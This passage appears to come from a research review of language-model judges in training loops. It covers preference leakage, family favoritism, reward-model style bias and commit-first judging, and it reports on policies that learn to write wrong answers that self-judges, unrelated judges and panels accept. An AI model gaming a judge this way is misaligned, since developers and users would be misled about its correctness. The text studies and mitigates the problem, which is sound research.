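| Before training | 60.8% | 82.5% | 76.0% | 0.422 |
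| Updated copy | 73.7% | 85.9% | 79.1% | 0.441 |
| Frozen copy | 62.7% | 85.0% | 76.5% | 0.442 |
| Larger frozen model | 73.1% | 79.8% | 79.9% | 0.471 |

The researchers conclude that judge and checker need to improve together. But the updated copy beat the frozen copy by a large margin, 11 points, only on the human-verified examples, which the researchers also used to choose when to stop training. On the other three tests, the advantage was 0.9, 2.6 and zero points. The larger frozen checker did slightly better than the updated copy on two of the four tests and much worse on medical answers. So a weak frozen checker seems to hurt results, but a strong one may do about as well as a checker that keeps learning.

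Training of the updated version also had to stop at the right time, which was after 130 steps. By step 200, accuracy on the human-verified examples had risen further, to 75.9%, but the correlation with people's ratings of summaries had dropped to 0.345, well below its starting value. The checker had become lenient, giving 3s and 4s to mediocre reasoning. Freezing the checker did not guarantee stability either, as the judge's accuracy on medical answers fell from 85.0% to 76.0% by the end of training with the frozen copy.

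To find the stopping point, Liu and colleagues combined the judge's accuracy A with the checker's average error e, expressed as a share of the 4-point scale:

stopping score = (A + 2 × (1 − e)) / 3

The checker's error counts twice because training depends on the difference between two of its scores, and both can be wrong. If the researchers had watched only accuracy, they would have stopped at step 180, when the judge had improved on only two of four outside tests. The method doesn't use human labels in the reward, but it still needs them to avoid training for too long.

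Finally, the researchers froze the judge from step 130 and used its verdicts to train Qwen3.6-27B as a policy. The policy's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 80.9% to 81.5%. Training with the original judge's verdicts instead lowered it to 79.0%. On two tests of following detailed instructions and procedures, the improved judge's verdicts raised scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points, compared with less than 0.1 and 0.6 points for the original's. Because the judge stayed frozen while the policy trained, the result supports improving a judge first and then freezing it, but does not test whether the judge should keep learning alongside the policy.

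## Separate judges that are related to the policy

A frozen copy of the policy starts with all of the policy's preferences. A developer can instead use a different model as the judge. That judge may still favor the policy's outputs if the two models belong to the same family, or if one was trained on text the other generated.

### How a judge's taste reaches another model

Developers often train a small model, called the student, on answers by a large model, and then use a large model to judge the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, argue that this inflates the student's scores, because the judge's preferences leak into the student through the training data. They distinguish three relations between the judge and the model that wrote the data:

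- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer either trained it further from the other's weights or trained it on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and so probably share much of their design and training data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 requests. The researchers trained three copies of Mistral 7B, one on each model's answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They used versions of both models without chatbot training, because that training might already have included text by one of the judges. The three large models then compared the trained copies' answers in pairs on two question sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

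The measure compares two judges, each with its own student. For each student,

excess = (W − M) / M

where W is the win rate that the student gets from its related judge, and M is the average of W and the win rate it gets from the other judge. The preference leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses.

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. The mean of these two rates, M, is 45.95%, so GPT-4o's rate is 19.9% above the mean. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, so Gemini's rate is 16.9% above their mean. The score is the average of the two excesses, 18.4%, which is close to the gap of 18.3 percentage points between the two judges.

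Each win for one student is a loss for the other, so both excesses come from that single gap. The score shows that the judges disagree in the direction favoritism would predict, but not which of them is partial. The researchers therefore had three people compare the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Relative to these human verdicts, Gemini favored its own student the most and Llama favored its own the least.

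Averaged over both sets of questions, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both students. The researchers later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 10% to 15% when paired with GPT-4o or Gemini but close to zero when paired with Llama. So leakage is common but not universal, even when the judge wrote all of the student's training data. The sizes are also unstable, since rewording the judges' prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.

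### Which relations and which kinds of training matter

The researchers compared the three relations using Mistral students and the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini, which had produced the highest score for Mistral. The other pairs would probably have shown less leakage.

| Relation between the judge and the author of the data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
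| Inheritance, same requests | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new requests | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, the trained Mistral student wrote answers, which were then used to train a fresh copy of Mistral. This second student was not trained on any text by GPT-4o or Gemini, yet the judges favored it almost as much as the first. A developer could therefore train a model on data from an apparently unrelated source model and still end up with one the judge favors, if the source model had been trained on the judge's outputs.

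Belonging to the same model family had a smaller effect. In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the score was 8.9%. In the different-series test, the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the score was 2.8%. The more distant relation may not explain the whole drop, because these older models are also weaker judges. A judge that often guesses gives both students a win rate near 50%, which alone would lower the score.

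The kind of training made an even bigger difference. The score was 23.6% for students that learned to reproduce the large model's answers. In another test, the students first learned from human-written answers and then wrote two answers to each request. The large model chose the better answer, and the students were trained on these choices with direct preference optimization. Their score was only 5.2%. When the large model's answers appeared only as examples in the prompt, without any training, the score was −2.7%.

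The second of these tests is closest to a loop in which a separate judge trains a policy. The judge influences the policy only through its verdicts, and the policy adopts the judge's preferences much less than it would if it were trained on the judge's text. But the test covered only one round of training, so it does not show whether the effect grows over many rounds. The leakage score rose with the share of training data that came from the large model, and there was no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared.

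### Families that favor their own

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied family favoritism without training any models. They used two model sizes from each of four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. In the main experiment, no judge scored its own text.

Each of the four judges compared all six pairs of families on 194 requests, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts in total. A family received full support from a judge when its answer won in both orders, and half support when the verdict changed with the order.

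An obvious way to measure favoritism is to compare the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives the others. By that measure Qwen seemed strongly biased, by 16 points, and Yi not at all. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, and across the four families this measure was almost perfectly correlated with ability (0.95). The researchers therefore compared the support that the same family received from different judges:

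| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other three judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The average difference is 6.7 points (Llama's difference doesn't exactly match its figures because of rounding). Yi's judge gave its own family slightly less than half the wins, but still far more than the other judges did.

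Average quality cannot explain these differences, because all the judges saw the same answers. When the researchers used a regression to adjust for each family's ability, answer length and several other factors, the effect of a shared family became slightly stronger. Two people also independently compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. On the pairs where they agreed, adjusting for their verdict did not reduce the effect either. But they agreed on only about two thirds of the pairs, so their verdicts are a rough guide to quality.

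The size of the effect depends on how one handles position bias. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict on 55.4% of pairs, so those pairs could not show favoritism. The average difference on the remaining pairs was 21.1 points, but a disproportionate share of them came from Qwen's judge, which was the most consistent. Without that judge, the average difference over all pairs fell from 6.7 to 3.7 points. Across 72 variants of the analysis, the average difference ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

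Awuni and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the smaller judges at full numerical precision and found nearly the same average, 6.6 points. This is weaker support than it seems. The larger models judged in the main experiment without scoring their own text, so the smaller ones presumably wrote the answers. If so, the smaller judges scored their own text in the repeat, and the result also reflects self-preference.

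Their average is consistent with the leakage scores. The same-series score of 8.9% corresponds to a gap of about 9 points between two judges, or 4.5 points each if both are equally biased. In the crossed experiment, the equivalent is about 5 points per judge, because part of the 6.7 comes from the other judges favoring their own families when those families were the opponents.

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues suggests that newer models may favor a sibling model almost as much as themselves. On average, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than judges from other families did. The researchers note that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it does not isolate favoritism toward the sibling. Judges also ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, but those seven include the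 sibling. If both averages weight all judges equally, they imply that judges raised their own answers by about 1.4 places and their sibling's by about 1.2, relative to judges from other families.

Two other checks found little or no family favoritism. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge gave a smaller Gemma model a win rate 3.8% higher than other judges did. The win rate was 2.6% higher for Llama and 2.8% lower for Qwen. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged explanations of how neural networks work internally. On one measure, each judge gave the system built on its own family's model a slightly higher score than the other judge did. On the other measure, GPT-5.4 gave lower scores than Gemini did, even to the GPT system.

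### Reward models and the styles they favor

In many training loops, the judge is a reward model that gives each answer a single score. Developers usually make one by further training an existing language model on choices between pairs of answers. The reward model can therefore pick up a preference for a certain style from both the original model and the answers in its training data.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on 4,800 answers that 24 language models had written to real users' requests. To measure how much an answer resembled a particular model's style, they used ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For model m,

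style score = L(m) − median of L over the other nine models

where L is the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Subtracting the median matters because some answers are predictable to every model. A high style score means that the answer is unusually predictable to model m in particular.

The researchers then computed the correlation between style scores and rewards. The absolute correlation averaged about 0.1 for each reward model, or roughly 1% of the variation in how the model ranked the answers. For individual styles, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variation. A reward model can therefore penalize one family's style while rewarding another's. The newest reward models were about as sensitive to style as the oldest one.

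These correlations do not prove bias, because the analysis did not control for answer quality. If one of the ten models writes especially well, good answers by other models may also be unusually predictable to it. The type of request could also matter if a reward model tends to give high scores on topics that one family handles well.

The results complicate a developer's choice of reward model. Malik and colleagues found that training goes better when the reward model and the policy start from the same language model. Fein and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that sensitivity to style may explain part of the advantage. That sensitivity may make the reward model better at comparing the policy's answers, or the reward model may simply reward them for sounding familiar. Only an evaluation by people or an unrelated judge could distinguish real improvement from a preference for familiar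 style.

A reward model from a different family than the policy can still bias the policy's style. A bonus that applies equally to all of the policy's answers cancels out in training. But if the reward model gives higher scores to Llama's style, for example, and some of a Qwen policy's answers sound more like Llama than others do, training will push the policy toward that style. Fein and colleagues reduced biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and position by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity, but they class sensitivity to style as too complex for that correction.

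Reward models also inherit preferences about content from the models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was of medium size by the usual statistical standard. The original models' probabilities for these words showed the same difference, which persisted when the researchers trained reward models from both families on identical data. One-word answers are far from ordinary use, but the result shows that training on the same human choices does not fully remove the preferences a judge inherits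 from its original model.

### Favoritism or a shared standard?

A related judge may share the policy's standard for a good answer. Suppose judge A prefers thorough answers and judge B prefers short ones, and each trains a student to write that way. If A gives its student 60% of the wins and B gives that student 40%, the leakage score is 20%. Yet each judge has applied its own standard fairly to both students, and readers may be just as divided. The crossed experiment has the same limitation, because it removes differences in quality that all judges recognize but not differences in what each family prefers.

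Several findings suggest that at least part of the effect comes from superficial features. Li and colleagues had a separate model rewrite the students' answers to remove either their style, their formatting or their particular wording. For GPT and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to between 9.0% and 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to about 14.5% when style or formatting was removed, and barely changed when the wording was removed. But rewriting also makes answers more alike, which gives any judge less reason to prefer one over another, and clear formatting can help readers.

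Recognition did not seem to explain why the judges favored their students. When asked whether a student's text was related to them, the judges did about as well as guessing or worse. The texts still carried distinctive traces, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart identified the writer of an answer 82.4% of the time.

Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave each fragment of text from their own family a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated effect of a shared family by 61%. The researchers caution that this figure is not the share of the effect caused by familiarity. They say a direct test would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

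Human verdicts can help show when a shared taste leads to mistakes. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already compared, including answers by "student" models trained on GPT's output, and measured which side GPT-4's mistakes favored. GPT-4 wrongly chose the favored side 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other. Telling it to be impartial did not help, but adjusting its verdicts using similar examples with human labels reduced the difference to 7.3 points. However, the paper's main text says the favored answers came from GPT-4's student, while its appendix says the pairs compared GPT-4's own answers with a student's. If the appendix is correct, the test would measure ordinary self-preference.

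A judge can also have a distinctive standard without favoring models that share it. In a small study, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favored stories by their own character or family only slightly. Judges were also no better at recognizing an author's character when the author belonged to their own family. Because models seem to have some special insight into themselves, Garg was concerned that the model best placed to monitor another might be one built from the same base, and that it might share the other's values and blind spots. Finding only slight favoritism does not settle that concern, since a monitor could be fair to every author and still miss the same problems as the model it monitors.

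## Judges from unrelated model families

A judge from another developer has less reason than a related one to like the policy's style or to repeat its mistakes. Where nobody trains a model to satisfy the judge, this expectation holds up fairly well. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve nine kinds of task, from sudoku to graduate-level science, and check solutions. They measured the benefit of a checker as

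verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the answers that pass the check are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. A developer could approach that gain by asking for new answers until the checker accepts one. Gains were generally largest when the checker came from another family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. They were also smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike, because the checker accepted more wrong answers.

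Training is a harder test because the policy keeps moving toward whatever the judge rewards. Zhou (2026) studied this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, first with a model that judged itself and then with unrelated judges.

### More acceptance, no more accuracy

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered questions from GSM8K, a public collection of school math word problems. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct solution, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance. The training program paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and applied direct preference optimization.

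Zhou kept the correct answers out of every prompt and the training signal. A separate program used them to check the policy's final answers to 1,319 other questions. The answers are whole numbers, so checking them leaves little room for dispute. Averaged over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When the reward came from the correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points without this inflation.

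The judge–truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Here it grew from about 51 points to 74. To see where it comes from, split the accepted answers into right and wrong ones. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

share accepted = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

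and subtracting the accuracy gives

judge–truth gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

This has the same form as the split Roytburg and colleagues used for bias, but the judge now passes or fails each answer on its own, without comparing it to another.

The reported numbers fit the formula. After training, the judge accepted right answers only 6 points more often than wrong ones. With 20% accuracy and 94% acceptance, it must have accepted about 93% of the wrong answers and 99% of the right ones. The formula then gives 0.80 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.74, which matches the gap between acceptance and accuracy. Zhou also ran many side experiments on a subset of 128 test questions, where accuracy after training was 30% and the false-positive rate was 89%. The formula's first term there is 0.70 × 0.89 = 0.62, and the measured gap was 0.61, so the judge must have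 rejected only about 5% of the right answers.

The gap can never be larger than the share of wrong answers, because a false-positive rate can't exceed 100%. A policy that is right 95% of the time has a gap of at most 5 points, even if its judge accepts every wrong answer. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the judge is good. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports a model that accepted 95.5% of its right answers on GSM8K but rejected only 45.3% of its wrong ones. At an accuracy of 90%, those rates would produce a gap of about 1 point.

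Using a bigger model did not eliminate the gap. Zhou repeated the self-judged training with four sizes of Qwen3, and the gap ended between 53 and 64 points for all four. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, had the smallest gap.

### Would an unrelated judge have noticed?

Zhou next showed the policy's answers to judges that had taken no part in the training. They too accepted more of its wrong answers afterward:

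| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |

The policy had therefore learned to write wrong answers that other models also accept, not just to exploit a quirk in its own weights. However, much of the leniency existed before training, which added only 9 points for Llama. Gemma, which is just as unrelated to the policy, did worse than the larger Qwen model.

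A panel of three judges did little better than its strictest member. Zhou counted an answer as accepted only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted it. In its best run, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 57% for Llama alone, and it averaged 65% over three runs. Three judges with the same individual rates but independent errors would have accepted 47%. After training, the panel newly accepted 255 wrong answers, and on 117 of those questions none of the three judges had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

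An unrelated judge might help more if it supplied the reward from the beginning. When Zhou trained the Qwen policy on Llama's verdicts, the gap ended at 40 points, with a standard deviation of 9 over three runs. A self-judged policy of the same size ended at 61 points on the same 128 questions, so using Llama as the judge removed about a third of the gap.

Part of that advantage probably existed before training, because Llama was the stricter judge. If it accepted 48% of wrong answers on this subset too, its gap before training was at most 33 points, compared with at most 45 for the self-judge. In that case, training widened the gap by at least 7 points with Llama and at least 16 with the self-judge. These rough figures suggest that Llama helped both by being stricter and by being somewhat harder to fool.

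Using the three-family panel as the reward was less successful. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, but accuracy did not change. The share of its wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Skill can matter more than family

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared judges from several families more directly. He trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, and each judge stayed frozen throughout. The judge saw a question and a worked solution and answered only "yes" or "no". These are the results for the three judges of similar size, all with the same policy of 0.5 billion parameters:

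| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% |

The judge from the policy's own family was fooled least. Before training, it was also the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across all twelve combinations of judge and policy, judges that were more skilled at the start tended to be fooled less (a rank correlation of −0.69), and within each family the larger judge did better. An unrelated judge can therefore be a worse choice than a related one if it is worse at the task.

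No policy's accuracy rose by more than 4 points on average at any time during training. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, which ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Training on correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5 points but did not clearly help the smaller one, so the judges did not cause the smaller policy's lack of progress.

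Many of the accepted answers were ordinary mistakes in fluent prose. In one that the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang found less transfer between families than Zhou did. Wrong answers that had fooled Qwen2.5-1.5B were hardly more convincing than usual to Llama 3.2 3B, though answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 partly fooled it as well. Policies trained with a Llama judge also began to introduce their results with "The answer is", a common phrase in Llama's own answers. A policy may therefore pick up an unrelated judge's habits during training and become more like it.

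### How much a panel adds

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far judges' errors overlap. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges would. The main panel consisted of five small open models, each used with two different prompts. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges counted as about 3.5.

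Stronger judges were more accurate, but their remaining errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Pairs of frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as pairs of Gemini models did (0.42 and 0.40).

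Some of this overlap may come from the test. If the answer key is wrong about a pair, three good judges will all disagree with it, and the calculation will count a shared error. This matters more for judges that make few real mistakes.

Adding weaker judges with different errors did not always help. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and open models counted as 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

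### Making the judge answer first

The remedy that worked in Zhou's experiment did not require another model. Zhou first tried telling Qwen3-4B to solve each problem itself and reject the policy's answer if uncertain. But that answer was already in the prompt, and Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in the 128-question subset.

Zhou then had the judge write its own answer first, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding that answer worked about as well. On the full test set, the judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before training and 1.0% after it, along with 97% of right answers.

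A judge that only reads an answer can accept it because it looks plausible, and training makes the policy's wrong answers look more plausible. If the judge instead solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer and then checks whether the two match, a wrong answer passes only when the judge reaches the same wrong answer. The false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed the judge's own error rate on those questions, and it will usually be much lower because there are many ways to get a problem wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems without seeing the policy's answer, so its false-positive rate can be at most about 7%. The judge that accepted 71.9% cannot have been solving the problems independently, even if it was told to.

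The comparison favored the remedy in one respect, because the policy was learning from a much better solver. The same weights solved 93% of the problems as a judge and about 20% as a policy, presumably because the policy had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Even so, when Zhou used the blind-solving judge as the reward for two short rounds of training, the policy's accuracy stayed about the same, although the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs.

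### When the judge cannot solve the problem

Zhou tested the limits of this remedy on computer code using best-of-many selection, in which a model writes several answers and the judge picks one. This involves no training, but having more answers to choose from gives the judge more chances to pick a convincing but wrong answer.

Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, and hidden tests determined which ones worked. The gap between the model's own verdicts and the test results was 20 points with one program per problem and 59 points when the model chose the best of 16. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

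Committing first reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B, from 37.8 to 22.7 points, and the 14B model did no better than that. For the 1.7B model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 58.8 to 63.7 points. (For these tests the judge committed to a sketch of an algorithm. Requiring a complete program gave similar results.)

The wording of the prompt could matter more than the judge's family. On the same programs, Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of −11 points under strict instructions, meaning it rejected too much, and +72 points under lenient ones.

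Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same limitation in a much stronger judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run in twelve rounds, and each round started from the two best programs so far. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests:

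| Task | Judge reads the program | Judge commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the winning program merged intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4, and Opus praised the line responsible. On the second task, Opus's own solution accepted malformed input, so comparing other programs with it rewarded those that made the same error.

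The perfect result on intervals may have involved some luck. When Gozel asked Opus to solve that task three times, it succeeded only once, so a different committed solution could easily have been wrong. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times and, as an ordinary judge, was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs. Testing a prospective judge on a few problems with known answers is an easy way to find out whether the remedy is safe.

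Gozel also examined the standard judge setups in nine popular software packages, and none of the 24 to which the remedy could apply made the judge commit first. Nine told it to work through the problem with the answer already in view, the approach that had failed in Zhou's test. (Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges.)

The remedy also seems weaker for questions about images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), telling judges to answer the question first increased their rejection of wrong answers by only 13%. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models solve medical image questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it.

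Several models can each commit to an answer, rather than just one model. In Liu (2026), *LLMs as a Jury*, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Four models from different families, including Qwen, each solved the problem once, and their most common answer determined which solution was chosen. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the chosen solution was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 30.0% when Qwen scored its own solutions. No method of choosing among those solutions could have done better than 56.7%. Some of the panel's advantage may come from the other models being better at these problems.

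A panel of solvers still fails when all its members make the same mistake, and their unanimous agreement then makes the wrong answer look most certain. Liu found no unanimous errors on the AIME problems, but all four models gave the same wrong answer to 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions on a broad multiple-choice test.

### How far the result extends

Zhou repeated the self-judged training with Gemma 3 12B, with less uniform results. In three of five runs, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and the gap between the two grew from 41 points to between 56 and 63. In the other two runs, acceptance did not rise, so whether it rises can depend on chance, at least over two rounds. Qwen3-4B, as an outside judge, accepted 35% of Gemma's wrong answers before training. It accepted 62% and 64% after two of the runs in which acceptance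 rose, and 31% after a run in which it did not.

The large gaps on school math depend on an artificial restriction. Zhou suppressed the policy's visible reasoning, which kept its accuracy low on problems that current models usually solve. Settings with high accuracy showed little or no gap, as the formula predicts. But the programming experiment let the model reason at length, and most of its programs still failed. A developer is most likely to face the problem when training a model on tasks at the edge of its ability, which are also the tasks where a judge is hardest to find.

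Both the hidden check and the remedy need answers that can be compared, which works for numbers but not for essays. For tasks without checkable answers, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a larger outside model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard. Policies trained against small Qwen3 judges earned ever higher scores from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. The decline was less severe when the training judge reasoned before its verdict. Because the standard is also a model, it may have blind spots of its own.

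### A shared blind spot is different from self-preference

Self-preference bias depends on who wrote the answer, whereas a judge with a shared blind spot accepts the same mistake from anyone. Llama and Gemma cannot be favoring their own work when they accept a Qwen model's wrong answers. Zhou's experiment does not measure self-preference, because no judge compares the policy's text with another model's.

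Shared errors can look like self-preference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grades were often especially inflated for models from the same company or family as that model, even though it had never read their answers.

Jin and colleagues tried to separate self-preference from blind spots. Each of their six models judged wrong answers by all six, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the researchers found that the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for the judge's own errors. A general preference for its own text should make a judge accept more of its own answers, right or wrong, so the researchers also compared equal numbers of both. The models favored their own answers in both cases, but by 7 points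 more on average when the answers were wrong. This suggests that self-preference and blind spots both contribute. However, the difference varied by model, with three showing a clearly larger preference for their own wrong answers, two showing almost no difference, and one tending to favor its own right answers more.

Replacing the judge with an unrelated model removes self-preference, because the new judge doesn't evaluate its own text. However, it may still miss the same mistakes as the original judge.
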